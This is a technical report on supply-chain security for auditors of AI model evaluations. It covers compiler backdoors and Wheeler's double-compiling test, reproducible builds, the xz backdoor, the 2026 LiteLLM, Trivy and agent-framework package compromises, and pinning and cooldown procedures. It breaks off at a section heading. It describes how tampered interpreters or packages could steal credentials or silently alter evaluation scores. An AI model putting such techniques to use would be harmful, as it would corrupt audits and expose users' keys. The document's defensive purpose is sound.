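Changes in other projects can make bootstrapping harder. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since 2013, so Guix has to build older versions first. Building the GNU C library, which most Linux programs use, has required Python since 2018. The usual Python interpreter itself needs a C library, so neither can easily be built first.

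Building from a small seed removes the inherited compiler, but someone still has to read the source of every tool along the way, because a back door written openly into one of them would pass to the rest. The resulting compiler could also serve as the second compiler in Wheeler's test. It would be a good choice because it doesn't descend from the compiler under suspicion, though the 25 MiB program could still introduce a back door.

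### What lies beneath a Python evaluation

Evaluation code is mostly Python, which changes where an attack could hide. Wheeler notes that a program run directly from its source has no separate compiled file to hide anything in. Python comes close to this, but its usual interpreter, CPython, saves partly compiled copies of many source files so that programs start faster next time. Someone who can alter a saved copy can make it differ from the source. An auditor can guard against this by deleting the saved copies before a run.

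The interpreter is a bigger concern. CPython is a compiled C program, so a compromised C compiler could alter the interpreter without changing CPython's source or the evaluation code. The altered interpreter could detect a common scorer and change some of its scores. Several packages in the Inspect Evals list also contain compiled parts, including numpy, pydantic and tiktoken.

The table lists the main layers and whether an auditor could replace each one with something that different people wrote.

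| Layer | Usual form | Is there a second implementation? |
|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter | CPython, mostly in C | Yes, PyPy, but some packages don't support it and it reuses much of CPython's standard library |
| C compiler | GCC | Yes, Clang |
| Numerical library | numpy, with a separate library for linear algebra | Several for the linear algebra, but no full replacement for numpy |
| Packages partly in Rust | pydantic and tiktoken | For the Rust compiler, partly: mrustc can build some versions of it. For the packages, no full replacement |
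| Compiler for Nvidia graphics processors | Nvidia's own, mostly closed | In part: Clang can do the first stage, but Nvidia's closed assembler normally does the last |
| Nvidia driver | Nvidia's own, partly closed | Not for ordinary AI work; independent drivers exist mainly for graphics |

Wheeler's test requires a second compiler that can build the first one, not a second implementation of Python. To check a copy of CPython built with GCC, an auditor could compile GCC's source with Clang, use the result to compile CPython's source, and compare the output with the copy in use. The auditor would need the same GCC version, settings and libraries as the original build. Many Python builds also let the compiler optimize the code using measurements from a trial run, which can vary between builds. The auditor might have to turn that feature off and ask the supplier to do the same.

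Clang is an imperfect choice for the second compiler. Its developers wrote it separately from GCC, but early versions had to be built with an existing compiler, often GCC. Wheeler recommends a second compiler that the suspect compiler has never compiled, even in an early version. That condition is hard to meet with modern compilers, which is another reason to value a compiler built from a small seed.

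An auditor can also compare a numerical library with a second implementation, but can't expect identical outputs, since two linear-algebra libraries may round differently in the last digit. A changed mark would still stand out, because most scoring consists of comparing text or counting passes and needs very little numerical work.

Outside checking is weakest for the graphics processor. Wheeler's test requires source code, and Nvidia doesn't publish all of the source for its compiler and driver. An outsider could run the test only if Nvidia provided that source, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. This matters less when the model runs on the developer's servers, since the graphics processors are then part of a system the auditor can't see anyway. It matters more when the auditor runs an open model or uses a local model as the grader, because the auditor's own results then depend on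 the closed software.

### How much an auditor should worry

The usual objection is that the attack almost never happens. Wheeler's main example from outside the laboratory is the Win32.Induc virus, found in 2009, which altered installed copies of the Delphi compiler so that the programs they built were infected too. That resembles the first half of Thompson's attack. Wheeler gives no example from outside Bell Labs of the second half, in which hidden code survives a rebuild of the compiler from clean source. Undetected attacks couldn't appear among his examples, but that alone isn't a reason to think there are many.

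Attackers also have easier options, such as stealing a maintainer's password, replacing a file on a download site or slipping a subtle bug into public source code. A compiler attack takes more skill and can break when its target changes. Inspect changes so often that hidden code looking for the exact text of its scorers could soon stop working. But Wheeler points out that an attacker can include several triggers. Some targets are also much more stable than Inspect. For example, the part of Python that compares two pieces of text has hardly any reason to change.

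The attack should be taken seriously because other checks depend on the compiler. A file in which a compiler has hidden code can still have the right hash, a valid signature and a truthful provenance record. Even an independent rebuild, in which someone else builds the same source and compares the files, can miss the hidden code. Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga (2025), in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux*, point out that if all the rebuilders use the same compromised compiler, they will all produce the same malicious file. This would be another common-mode failure. A similar doubt arises when a coding model writes or repairs the evaluation code, although people can read what the model has written.

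Both arguments are right, but they lead different people to different decisions. An auditor with a few weeks and a small budget should begin by fixing package versions and marking answers again by hand, which will catch faults that are far more likely than a compromised compiler. Organisations that supply compilers and interpreters to thousands of users have much more reason to run Wheeler's test, because one result covers everyone whose file has the same hash. Wheeler expected few people to want to run the test themselves and suggested that trusted organisations, such as government agencies, could run it and publish the hashes. Suppliers would have to help by recording how they built each release, which Fedora had not done.

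With less work, an individual auditor can score the same saved log on two machines whose Python interpreters came from different compilers, since most scorers can rerun on a log without calling the model. In the invented example of 200 tasks, if an altered interpreter on one machine had changed 30 passes to fails, the other machine would give 60 passes instead of 30. This check works only if the log contains the model's real answers. The interpreter that runs the evaluation also writes the log, and an altered one could shorten the answers before saving them. For a high-stakes result, the auditor should therefore also run some of the original tasks on the second machine.

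## Rebuilding from source: the xz backdoor and Python packages

Wheeler's test is for compilers, but an auditor can check any other program by independently rebuilding it from source and comparing the result with the published file. A match is strong evidence that nobody altered the program between its source and the download. However, two builds of the same source often produce different files even when nobody has tampered with either.

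A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, environment and instructions gets the same file, bit for bit. This requirement is strict, but Drexel and colleagues point out that a single bit can separate a safe program from an unsafe one. They cite an old off-by-one error in OpenSSH, the usual program for remote logins.

### Why honest builds differ

| Cause | How it changes the file | Usual remedy |
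|---|---|---|
| Time | The build writes the current date into the file | Build tools read a fixed date from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| File order | Different machines list the same files in a different order | Sort the list before packing the files |
| Paths | The compiler stores the name of the folder it ran in | Store relative paths, or always build in the same folder |
| Randomness | A tool makes up a random name or number | Fix the starting value of the random numbers |
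| Tool versions | A newer compiler produces different instructions | Record the exact version of every tool and install the same ones |

Debian, a volunteer project that distributes a version of Linux, keeps a list of such problems. In November 2023 the list had 422 entries, and by Drexel and colleagues' count 30% of them involved timestamps, 17% randomness and 16% paths. Holger Levsen has worked on reproducible builds since 2014. In his talk to Debian developers, *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026), he listed timestamps six times before naming any other common cause.

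Many fixes are small. Drexel and colleagues found that fwupd, which updates the firmware of Linux machines, was not reproducible because its build compressed a file with Python's gzip library, which wrote the time into the file's header. They sent a correction to fwupd's developers, who accepted it, so every version of Linux that ships the new release will benefit.

Early projects avoided the differences by building inside a tightly controlled virtual machine. Bitcoin Core did this from 2011 to show that nobody had altered the program to steal wallets, and the Tor Browser followed two years later. The method is slow and can't remove randomness that comes from the build itself. Most projects now combine a controlled environment with changes to the build tools.

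### How a rebuild works in practice

Debian builds packages on its own machines and, for each build, saves a file listing the installed tools and their versions. A rebuilder fetches the source, downloads the listed versions from Debian's archive of old packages, and builds the package again in a clean environment. The rebuilder then compares the result with the copy that Debian distributes and publishes whether the two match.

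This doesn't take much equipment. Drexel and colleagues set up their own verifier for Arch Linux, another version of Linux, on a refurbished PC, although they needed larger machines for the first full run and the biggest packages. The verifier checked for new packages every five minutes and marked each one as good, bad or unknown. A package was marked "bad" if it failed to build or if the rebuilt copy differed from the original, so the mark was not evidence of tampering. At that time, in November 2023, 75.8% of Arch packages were reproducible in the Reproducible Builds project's own tests.

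The verifier also exposed a mistake that nobody had noticed. Sixteen packages related to Certbot, a program that obtains security certificates for websites, did not match, although there was no attack. Arch's build tools had installed the dependencies before updating the version number, so the official packages were built with a different version of one dependency than their own instructions required.

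A verdict only protects users if somebody acts on it. Méndez Veiga and Hänggi (2025), in *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing*, knew of no package manager or app store that used these verdicts to warn users or block a download. Since May 2026, Debian's software has kept a new package out of the next release if a rebuild can't match it. It also keeps out new versions of packages that used to match and no longer do. Levsen says that maintainers can ask for exceptions and that older packages which have never matched can stay for now. Compiled packages must also come from Debian's own build machines to enter the next release (Debian, 2026).

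The results are good. In May 2026, rebuilds for ordinary PC processors matched 97.2% of packages in the next release, forky, and 95.6% in the current one, trixie. For packages that run on any processor, which include most pure Python packages, the shares were 98.3% and 91.7%. The share was lower for trixie's security updates, at 82.7% for PC processors, but only 15 source packages accounted for the shortfall. Users can also check their own machines with a short command. On the machine in Levsen's example, 60 of 2,268 installed packages were not reproducible.

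Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates this work, runs a harder test that varies the build conditions to find hidden causes of differences between builds. In June 2026, 95.4% of forky's packages passed this test on PC processors. A package can fail it and still match when a rebuilder repeats Debian's original conditions, and that match is what matters to someone checking a published file.

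Rebuilding becomes harder as software ages. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study in which researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions from F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps. F-Droid had already matched each version once. The researchers rebuilt 83% of them, and 94% of those were still identical, which confirmed about 78% of the original matches. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed builds. An auditor who may have to defend a result years later should therefore keep copies of the dependencies and build tools, because a list of names and version numbers may not be enough to find them again.

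### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression programs that many versions of Linux include. On 29 March 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund revealed that a recent release contained a back door. It let an attacker with the right key run commands on vulnerable servers without logging in. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) traces the back door to someone using the name Jia Tan, who had sent the project useful improvements since 2021 and later became a co-maintainer. The main developer was working on the project as an unpaid hobby.

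For each xz release, GitHub automatically generated archives of the public repository, and the maintainers uploaded separate, signed archives. In the February 2024 release, the uploaded archives contained an altered build script that was not in the repository. The backdoor was in the repository, disguised as test data, but it had no effect until the script added it to the program.

A Linux distributor who built from the uploaded archive got the back door. A rebuilder who started from the same archive would have got it too, and the two builds could have matched perfectly. Lins and colleagues point out that, in general, a reproducible build doesn't help when it starts from a compromised archive. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra script. The signature didn't protect users, because a maintainer had made the release. It may even have led careful users to choose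 the compromised archive, since GitHub's automatic archives carry no developer's signature.

Comparing archives with repositories produces many false alarms, because developers who write in C often add ready-made build files to their archives to make the program easier to build on different systems. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on. They found that 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates from the repository. They couldn't establish the exact origin of the code in 9 others, and the rest used archives that the developers had made separately.

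Auditors also can't verify source code just by checking that distributors agree on it. After the xz attack, volunteers launched whatsrc.org, which had indexed almost 250,000 source archives by May 2024. The developer known as kpcyrd used it to look up version 5.9 of zsh, a command-line program. According to Reproducible Builds (2024), various Linux distributions seemed to use the same source code for zsh, but it didn't match the project's Git repository. Such differences are often harmless, but someone has to examine them to find out.

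An auditor should therefore start from one exact commit in the public repository, because other people have had a chance to review that version. The auditor should then compare any release archive with the commit and ask for an explanation of every extra or altered file. Building xz from the repository would have left the backdoor inactive. That would not have worked if Jia Tan had also put the script in the repository, although more people might then have seen it.

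Lins and colleagues also recommend that projects store the commands that generate their test files, rather than storing finished files that nobody can read. The advice suits evaluation projects, whose repositories may contain large data files that reviewers rarely open.

### How many Python packages match

Python packages have one more stage where something can change. A project normally publishes a source archive and a wheel, the ready-to-install file that most users get. Maintainers build the wheel themselves or on a rented service and upload it to PyPI, which keeps no complete record of how they made it. A clean repository is therefore weak evidence that the wheel is clean. For example, one malicious release of LiteLLM had a clean source tag.

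Dietrich and White (2026), in *No Snake Oil*, tested how often an outsider can rebuild a popular wheel using two tools, Macaron from Oracle and OSS Rebuild from Google. They took up to five recent releases of each of about 2,400 packages from a popularity ranking. They excluded releases that contained compiled code because it is hard to reproduce and neither tool could build it. This left 10,449 releases, and the runs took about 24 days on one Apple computer. The percentages in the table are shares of all 10,449 releases.

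| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a wheel | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Wheel identical to the published one | 1,092 (10.5%) | 1,131 (10.8%) |
| Wheel equivalent after ignoring harmless differences | 3,588 (34.3%) | 4,374 (41.9%) |

Many of the rebuilds failed before the build began because the tool couldn't identify the repository or commit the release came from. A provenance record should help with this, but it can also point to the wrong commit. The record for freezegun 1.5.2, a package for testing code that depends on the time, listed the commit that had started the release process. That process then made another commit to update the version number, so when Macaron used the commit in the record, it built version 1.5.1 instead.

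Most differences between wheels were in files that describe the package, for example in a line naming the tool that built it. Every wheel also contains a list of hashes of its files, so changing one line in a file also changes the list. Dietrich and White wrote a tool, daleq4py, with rules for ignoring differences that can't affect how the package behaves. They applied it only where the Python source in the wheel matched the commit that the rebuild used.

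These rules are useful because a reviewer who gets an alarm for more than 80% of rebuilds will soon stop reading the alarms. But the auditor has to trust the rules, and an attacker could look for one that ignores too much. Dietrich and White reviewed the rules by hand but have no formal proof that they are safe. The tool records which rules it applied, so an auditor can check the reason for each match.

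Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, ran a broader test. They took the latest release of 34,005 packages from PyPI and the main registries for JavaScript, Rust and Ruby, and included compiled code. Their program used only information that any outsider could get from the registry, the linked repository and provenance records. It counted a match at three levels:

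- the whole file was identical;
- the contents were identical, but details of the packing, such as dates, differed;
- the code was identical, but files that don't run, such as documentation, differed.

For PyPI packages without a provenance record, the program produced something to compare in 49.1% of cases, and 64.6% of those matched at one of the three levels, which is about 32% of the sample. The share among all such packages is probably lower, because the researchers left out packages with no link to a public repository. But a better program could have matched some that this one missed.

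The main obstacle was missing information. When Solarin and colleagues built each package twice in their own environment, the two results were identical in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the registry. They also examined 134 packages whose rebuilds didn't match the published file exactly and identified 185 causes. About 61% of the causes were different tool versions, files that the release process had generated, or changes that it had made to the source. For example, the developers of tidesurf 0.2.1 had used version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that turns Python-like code into C. Nobody had recorded which version was needed, and the rebuild used version 3.2.6, which produced different C files.

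Packages with provenance records did much better, mostly because the projects that publish these records seem to have tidier builds. The researchers rebuilt the same packages with and without the records. On PyPI, using the records raised the share of matches by only 3.6 percentage points, but these packages beat the general sample by 39.9 points even when the program ignored the records. A record usually names the source and the release process but omits many of the tool versions, so an auditor who wants to repeat a build should ask for those as well. Building inside attested hardware could make a record harder to falsify, but someone would still have to include the tool versions in it.

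The gap between PyPI and Debian comes mainly from who builds the packages. Debian controls the build machines and records the details of each build, while PyPI accepts finished files from thousands of projects that work in different ways. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the studies chose packages differently and used different definitions of a match, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain fully.

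### What a match leaves open

A match connects a file to its source, but the source may still be malicious, or it may just be wrong, as it was for Inspect's exact() and f1() scorers until October 2026. If all the rebuilders use the same compromised compiler, their files can also match while containing hidden code that the compiler added.

The rebuilders also share software. Levsen counts five or six rebuilding services for Debian and about five for Arch, all running rebuilderd. If that program compared files incorrectly, every service could publish the same wrong result. More services would still help against a dishonest operator or a break-in at one of them. Levsen encouraged his audience to set up their own, asking whether they really wanted to put all their trust in him.

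### Rebuilding an evaluation harness

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much of an evaluation harness an outsider can rebuild. The general studies suggest that the share today is well below 100%. At least five of the 15 direct dependencies of Inspect Evals 0.30.0 (hf_xet, numpy, pillow, pyyaml and tiktoken) are normally distributed as compiled files, and pydantic depends on another package that is also distributed this way. Dietrich and White excluded such packages, and Solarin and colleagues found that their rebuilds match far less often than those of pure Python packages.

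Verification can fail for popular packages too. Solarin and colleagues also tried 100 of the most downloaded PyPI packages that OSS Rebuild did not yet cover, and neither their program nor OSS Rebuild could verify 71 of them. In the other study, OSS Rebuild failed on version 1.83.13 of LiteLLM, one of the gateways that evaluators use, because OSS Rebuild didn't support the project's build tool. Macaron failed on a trial version of LiteLLM 1.84.0 because it couldn't get the exact build tool that the project required.

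An auditor should expect some packages not to match when rebuilt. Suppose a harness needs 40 packages and each has a 90% chance of matching, a much higher rate than either study found for PyPI. On average, four packages would still need a closer look.

The evaluation code and the scorer are the best place to start, because they determine the scores and are mostly plain Python. A wheel of plain Python contains the source files themselves, so the auditor can compare them with the chosen commit without building anything. Dietrich and White made this comparison for the releases they had rebuilt, ignoring comments and layout. The Python files matched for 83.9% of the releases rebuilt with Macaron and 93.8% of those rebuilt with OSS Rebuild. Some of the others failed only because the release process had generated or rewritten a file, and the project should be able to explain that difference.

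For a compiled package such as numpy, the auditor can build a copy from the repository and use it to rescore the saved log, even if the copy doesn't match the published file. If the marks stay the same, the published numpy probably didn't change them during scoring, though both copies could share a fault from the source. If the marks change, the auditor has a short list of packages to investigate.

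## Trivy and LiteLLM, March 2026: pinning trusted releases

Few auditors have time to rebuild every package. A quicker option is pinning, in which the auditor chooses one release, checks it and accepts no other. Two linked attacks in March 2026 showed how well different kinds of pin work. Attackers first tampered with Trivy, a free program that scans software for security flaws, and then with the LiteLLM gateway.

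### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy belongs to the security company Aqua Security. According to Aqua Security's *Update* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system in late February and stole an access token, which works like a password for programs. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. The project explains in *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (GitHub, 2026) that an attacker who held one of the old credentials could have read the new ones as the team issued them.

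On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4, which stayed available for a little over three hours. They also replaced the code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy inside other projects' build systems, so anyone who requested one of those versions by its label got the attackers' code. Three days later, the attackers used a different set of stolen credentials to put two more malicious versions of Trivy on Docker Hub, a site for container images.

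The malicious code copied passwords and keys from the machine and sent them to the attackers. In trivy-action it did so before the real scan, which then ran as usual, so users saw the results they expected.

LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy to check their code. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), gives three causes: every step of the build ran in one shared environment, the credentials for publishing releases were permanently stored there, and the build installed Trivy without fixing its version. Dholakia and Jaff believe that a malicious version of Trivy read the credentials during a security scan.

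LiteLLM's public source code did not contain the malicious code, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, which Python reads whenever it starts, so the code ran even if nobody used LiteLLM. Both versions stole credentials. Nobody has reported that they changed a model's answers, but a gateway like LiteLLM carries every question and answer, so a different malicious version could have changed them.

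LiteLLM says the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible, since PyPI runs the registry and received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. Over the 2 hours 32 minutes, machines downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute would have produced roughly 258,000 installs in that period, so PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all installs had no pin and took the newest version.

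The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, also controlled the chief executive's GitHub account. They used it to close a user's public warning 61 minutes after it appeared, according to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. Of the 334 comments under the warning, 293 were generic phrases such as "Thanks for the tip!", probably posted from stolen accounts. An auditor who hears of a problem with a package should therefore look for news beyond the project's own pages.

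### How LiteLLM was exposed to Trivy

Boost Security, which sells protection for build systems, agrees that Trivy was the most likely way in but couldn't confirm the usual explanation. LiteLLM's scanning job installed Trivy as a Linux package, and every log Boost Security sampled from 19 to 24 March showed the clean version, 0.69.3. It also found no use of trivy-action in LiteLLM's GitHub workflows. That contradicts LWN.net's *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*, which attributes the compromise to a movable reference to trivy-action. Boost Security thinks someone may have downloaded the malicious program or container image directly, perhaps on a developer's machine.

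LiteLLM's account could still be right. The sampled logs don't cover every run, and the Trivy project lists Linux packages among the ways that version 0.69.4 reached users, although Boost Security does not. LiteLLM hired Mandiant, Google's security firm, to confirm the source. If LiteLLM never used trivy-action, pinning it would not have helped.

### Why a checking tool is an attractive target

A scanner often runs with wide access because it has to read much of a project. Boost Security counted more than 230 secrets that LiteLLM's scanning job could access, including the password for publishing on PyPI and keys for dozens of AI services. The scan needed hardly any of these. People also tend to believe a scanner's output and stop looking when it finds nothing.

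An evaluation harness is in much the same position, because it runs in the same environment as the evaluator's keys and readers of the audit rely on its scores. The evaluator can limit the damage by running each step separately with only the keys it needs. For example, the step that marks answers doesn't need the password for publishing the report.

Giskard, a company that sells tests for AI systems, described its own exposure the day after the attack. Dora and Berenstein (2026), in *LiteLLM supply chain compromise*, say that some of Giskard's services use LiteLLM but had pinned a clean version, so its commercial customers were safe. However, three of its open-source packages could bring in LiteLLM as a dependency, and anyone who installed or updated them on 24 March might have received a malicious version.

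Giskard could pin LiteLLM on its own servers, but strict pins in a published package can cause the kind of version conflict that Inspect Evals ran into. An auditor therefore can't assume that an evaluation company's precautions extend to the packages it publishes. Giskard's statement, written within a day, is also self-reported and doesn't show how evaluators in general fared.

### Grades of pinning

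| What the user specifies | What can still change | Effect in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A version range, such as "LiteLLM 1.80 or later" | The version, with each new installation | Let in the malicious LiteLLM |
| An exact version, such as LiteLLM 1.82.6 | The set of files in that release, within limits | Kept out the malicious LiteLLM |
| A movable tag, such as trivy-action 0.34.2 | The code behind the label | Let in the malicious trivy-action |
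| A commit hash | Anything the code downloads when it runs | Kept out the malicious trivy-action, with an exception for some old commits |
| A file hash for every dependency, in a lockfile | Nothing in the listed files | Kept out the malicious LiteLLM if the lockfile was older than the attack |

A version number and a tag look alike but offer different protection. On PyPI, the attackers had to publish new version numbers, so anyone who had pinned 1.82.6 was safe. On GitHub, a tag is a label that people with enough access can move to different code. The attackers copied the author's name, dates and description from each original commit, so the project's history looked normal at a glance. Container images also have movable labels. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) lists "latest" among those affected, but users who had requested an image by its hash were safe.

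GitHub can lock a release against later changes, and the Trivy project credits this feature with protecting the one tag that the attackers didn't move. Aqua Security also suggests that the attackers may have left that tag alone because it already pointed to the code they based their forgeries on. GitHub also showed its "Immutable" badge beside the malicious tags, perhaps because the attackers locked the releases after changing them. Aqua Security therefore recommends pinning to the full commit hash.

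Some people who pinned trivy-action to a commit still ran malicious code. Commits from before April 2025 fetched a second component, setup-trivy, by a movable tag, and the attackers had moved all seven of that component's tags. Pinning trivy-action to one of these older commits therefore did not pin setup-trivy. An evaluation pinned to one commit has the same weakness if it downloads a dataset or container image by name when it runs.

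A commit hash also doesn't show who approved the code. To build the malicious Trivy, the attackers replaced a reference to a standard build step with the hash of a commit they had written under another developer's name. An auditor should check that a commit exists and that it belongs to the project's main branch or a genuine release.

Pinning an exact version on PyPI leaves a smaller gap. A release can contain several files for different kinds of machine, and until July 2026 a project could add files to a release of any age. Someone with a stolen publishing token could have added a malicious file to an old version that many people had pinned. PyPI knew of no such attack, but it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). The change affects few legitimate projects; a count in the Python forum discussion *Restricting "open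 ended" releases on PyPI?* found 1,295 that had added a file that late in about a year. PyPI asks users not to rely on the limit yet, so pinning file hashes is still safer.

A lockfile helps against tampering only if it includes those hashes. PyPI warns that the common command `pip freeze` doesn't make a proper lockfile, because it records only package names and version numbers.

Two groups of users were safe because of how their copies were built. LiteLLM's official container images pin their dependencies and didn't use the malicious packages. Homebrew, a package manager for Macs, compiles Trivy from the public source, and the attackers had never put their code in Trivy's main branch. Instead, they altered the release process to download the code during the build, so an independent rebuild from that branch would not have matched the published program. Aqua Security's own Homebrew channel,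 however, did distribute the malicious version.

### What a pin costs

Pinning a version blocks security fixes as well as malicious releases. Real Python's *Supply Chain Security for the Age of AI-Speed Exploits*, a tutorial updated in October 2026, warns that AI tools make it easier to turn a published fix into a working attack, so attacks can now arrive within hours of the fix. The danger depends on how the auditor uses the software. A harness that connects only to a model provider has little exposure to attackers. An auditor who opens logs from strangers is more exposed, and would want the changes made to Inspect at the end of October for handling such logs. Pins also preserve unintentional bugs, such as the old ones in exact() and f1().

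A pin gives no protection if the first version pinned is malicious, so the choice of that version matters most. An evaluator who made a first lockfile at 11:00 UTC on 24 March could have recorded the hash of the malicious LiteLLM. The installer would then have accepted that file as correct every time. PyPI's removal of the file would have stopped later downloads from PyPI, but not installations from the evaluator's own stored copy.

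### Waiting before adopting a release

A waiting period, or cooldown, reduces the risk of choosing a bad version. The installer ignores any release younger than a set age, such as three days, which gives other people time to find and remove malicious files. The common Python installers uv and pip now have a setting for this.

The malicious releases of 2026 usually didn't last long:

| Release | Time available |
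|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 2 hours 32 minutes, by PyPI's count |
| telnyx, another Python package that the same group attacked | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Trivy 0.69.4 | About 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, as container images | About 10 hours |
| Microsoft's agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes |
| Microsoft's agent-framework 1.26.2 | About 8 minutes |

Waiting even one day would have kept out every release in the table. It would have protected less against the moved trivy-action tags, because their version numbers were old and the attackers had copied the original dates.

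The last two rows come from an attack on 17 November 2026. The target was agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents, which evaluators could use as a scaffold. Version 1.26.1 appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC, and the security company Endor Labs detected it within three minutes, according to its report *agent-framework compromised*. PyPI quarantined that version, but two minutes later the attackers uploaded 1.26.2, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. They evidently still had permission to publish. TechRadar used the package's average traffic to make a rough estimate of 150 downloads.

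Both versions ran a credential stealer through a .pth file, as LiteLLM 1.82.8 had done. They also installed the genuine core of the framework, so a user who only tested whether it still worked would have noticed nothing. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the second version was harder to spot, because the attackers restored a file they had altered in the first and gave the .pth file a harmless-looking name.

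Microsoft made some of its repositories private while it investigated, according to Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026). At the end of November, the company still couldn't say when the framework's repository would reopen, ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports. While it was closed, outsiders couldn't use the official repository to compare the package with its source.

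Waiting only helps if somebody finds the problem in the meantime. Endor Labs found the agent-framework attack quickly, but luck played a part in the discovery of the LiteLLM attack. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malicious code disrupted his computer. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that a bug in the malware kept starting new processes until the machine failed. Better-written malware might have lasted longer than three days, since the xz backdoor went unnoticed for at least four weeks.

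A change aimed at evaluation scores could go undetected for even longer. Security companies look for signs such as stolen keys and connections to unknown servers, and a scorer that wrongly fails long answers produces neither. Waiting before adopting a new release therefore works well against ordinary theft but gives little protection against a subtle change to the scores.

Security fixes need an exception to the waiting period. PyPI recommends combining the wait with a regular check for known flaws, and the popular update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the wait by default for security updates. An auditor who needs a brand-new release for another reason, such as support for a new model, can review the changes by hand before using it.

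### A procedure for trusted releases

The following procedure suits an auditor with a small team. The first four steps happen before the audit begins.

1. **Choose a release at least 14 days old.** By then, PyPI should no longer accept new files for it. Apply the same cut-off date to every dependency, and search security advisories for known problems. An audit starting on 1 December 2026 would use releases from 17 November or earlier, so it couldn't use Inspect Evals 0.30.0, which came out on 23 November.

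2. **Make a lockfile with file hashes.** Record commit hashes for code from GitHub, and hashes for container images and datasets. Look for anything that the software downloads while running, and fix that too.

3. **Review the files before installing them.** Unpack each package without starting Python in an environment that contains it. Look for .pth files and ask the project to explain any that seem unnecessary. This would have exposed LiteLLM 1.82.8 and both malicious versions of agent-framework. LiteLLM's team offers a useful model for the rest of the review. To clear its older releases, it computed each file's hash, searched for known traces of the attack and compared the contents with the matching commit. If time is short, the evaluation code and scorer come first.

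4. **Test the scorer on answers that people have already marked.** Include long answers, empty ones and numbers with different rounding.

5. **Record the decision.** Keep the lockfile, the source and the packages themselves where neither the developer nor the evaluator can change them. Note who reviewed what, when, and which differences they accepted. Include the lockfile's hash in the audit report, so that anyone who later receives the lockfile can confirm that it is the right one.

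6. **Install only from the stored copies.** Eric Paulsen, of the software company Coder, gave similar advice to Help Net Security after the agent-framework attack. He also recommended deleting the build environment after each job, using credentials that expire within an hour and blocking connections to any address not on an approved list. For an evaluation, that list might contain little more than the model provider.

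7. **Renew the release on a fixed schedule, for example every three months, and sooner after a relevant security warning.** Review the changes since the last trusted version, then run both versions of the scorer on the same saved log and explain every mark that differs. Don't change versions halfway through an audit unless the old one is unsafe or wrong. If it is, rerun the affected tasks and report both sets of results.

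8. **Trace past audits when a release turns out to be bad.** The records from step 5 show which audits used it. If it could have stolen credentials, replace every key that the machine could reach and rebuild the machine from a clean copy. Returning to an older version doesn't make stolen keys safe again. If it could have changed scores, mark the saved answers again with a clean scorer, and rerun the tasks if the release could also have changed the log.

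Auditors could share this work by publishing a common list of approved releases. The list would save each auditor hours of review, but they would all inherit any mistake its reviewers made. Each auditor should still test the scorer with its own hand-marked answers.

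## LiteLLM, October 2026: a malicious release with valid signatures

On 21 October 2026, a second malicious release of the LiteLLM gateway appeared. In the first attack, in March, the attackers had used stolen credentials to upload their files directly to PyPI. This time the attacker made LiteLLM's own release system build, sign and publish the malware, so some of the usual checks on a release would have passed.

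### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM announced a new release system within a week of the March attack. According to LiteLLM, the system ran build stages in isolated environments, added stronger security checks and kept releases separate from other work. Its aims included limiting what each package could access and reducing the number of secrets in the build environment (LiteLLM, 2026).

IT-Administrator's German-language report *LiteLLM* describes the protections in place by October. Releases went through a private repository. LiteLLM published to PyPI using Trusted Publishers, a feature that removes the need for a stored publishing password. The build job proves which repository and workflow (a scripted series of build steps) it belongs to, and PyPI gives it an upload token that expires after 15 minutes. LiteLLM also signed its container images and locked their version tags.

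An authorised engineer had to start each release, and an account tied to one device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. These were sensible responses to the March attack. There was no longer a permanent PyPI password to steal, but anyone who controlled the release system could still publish through it.

### From an exposed key to a published release

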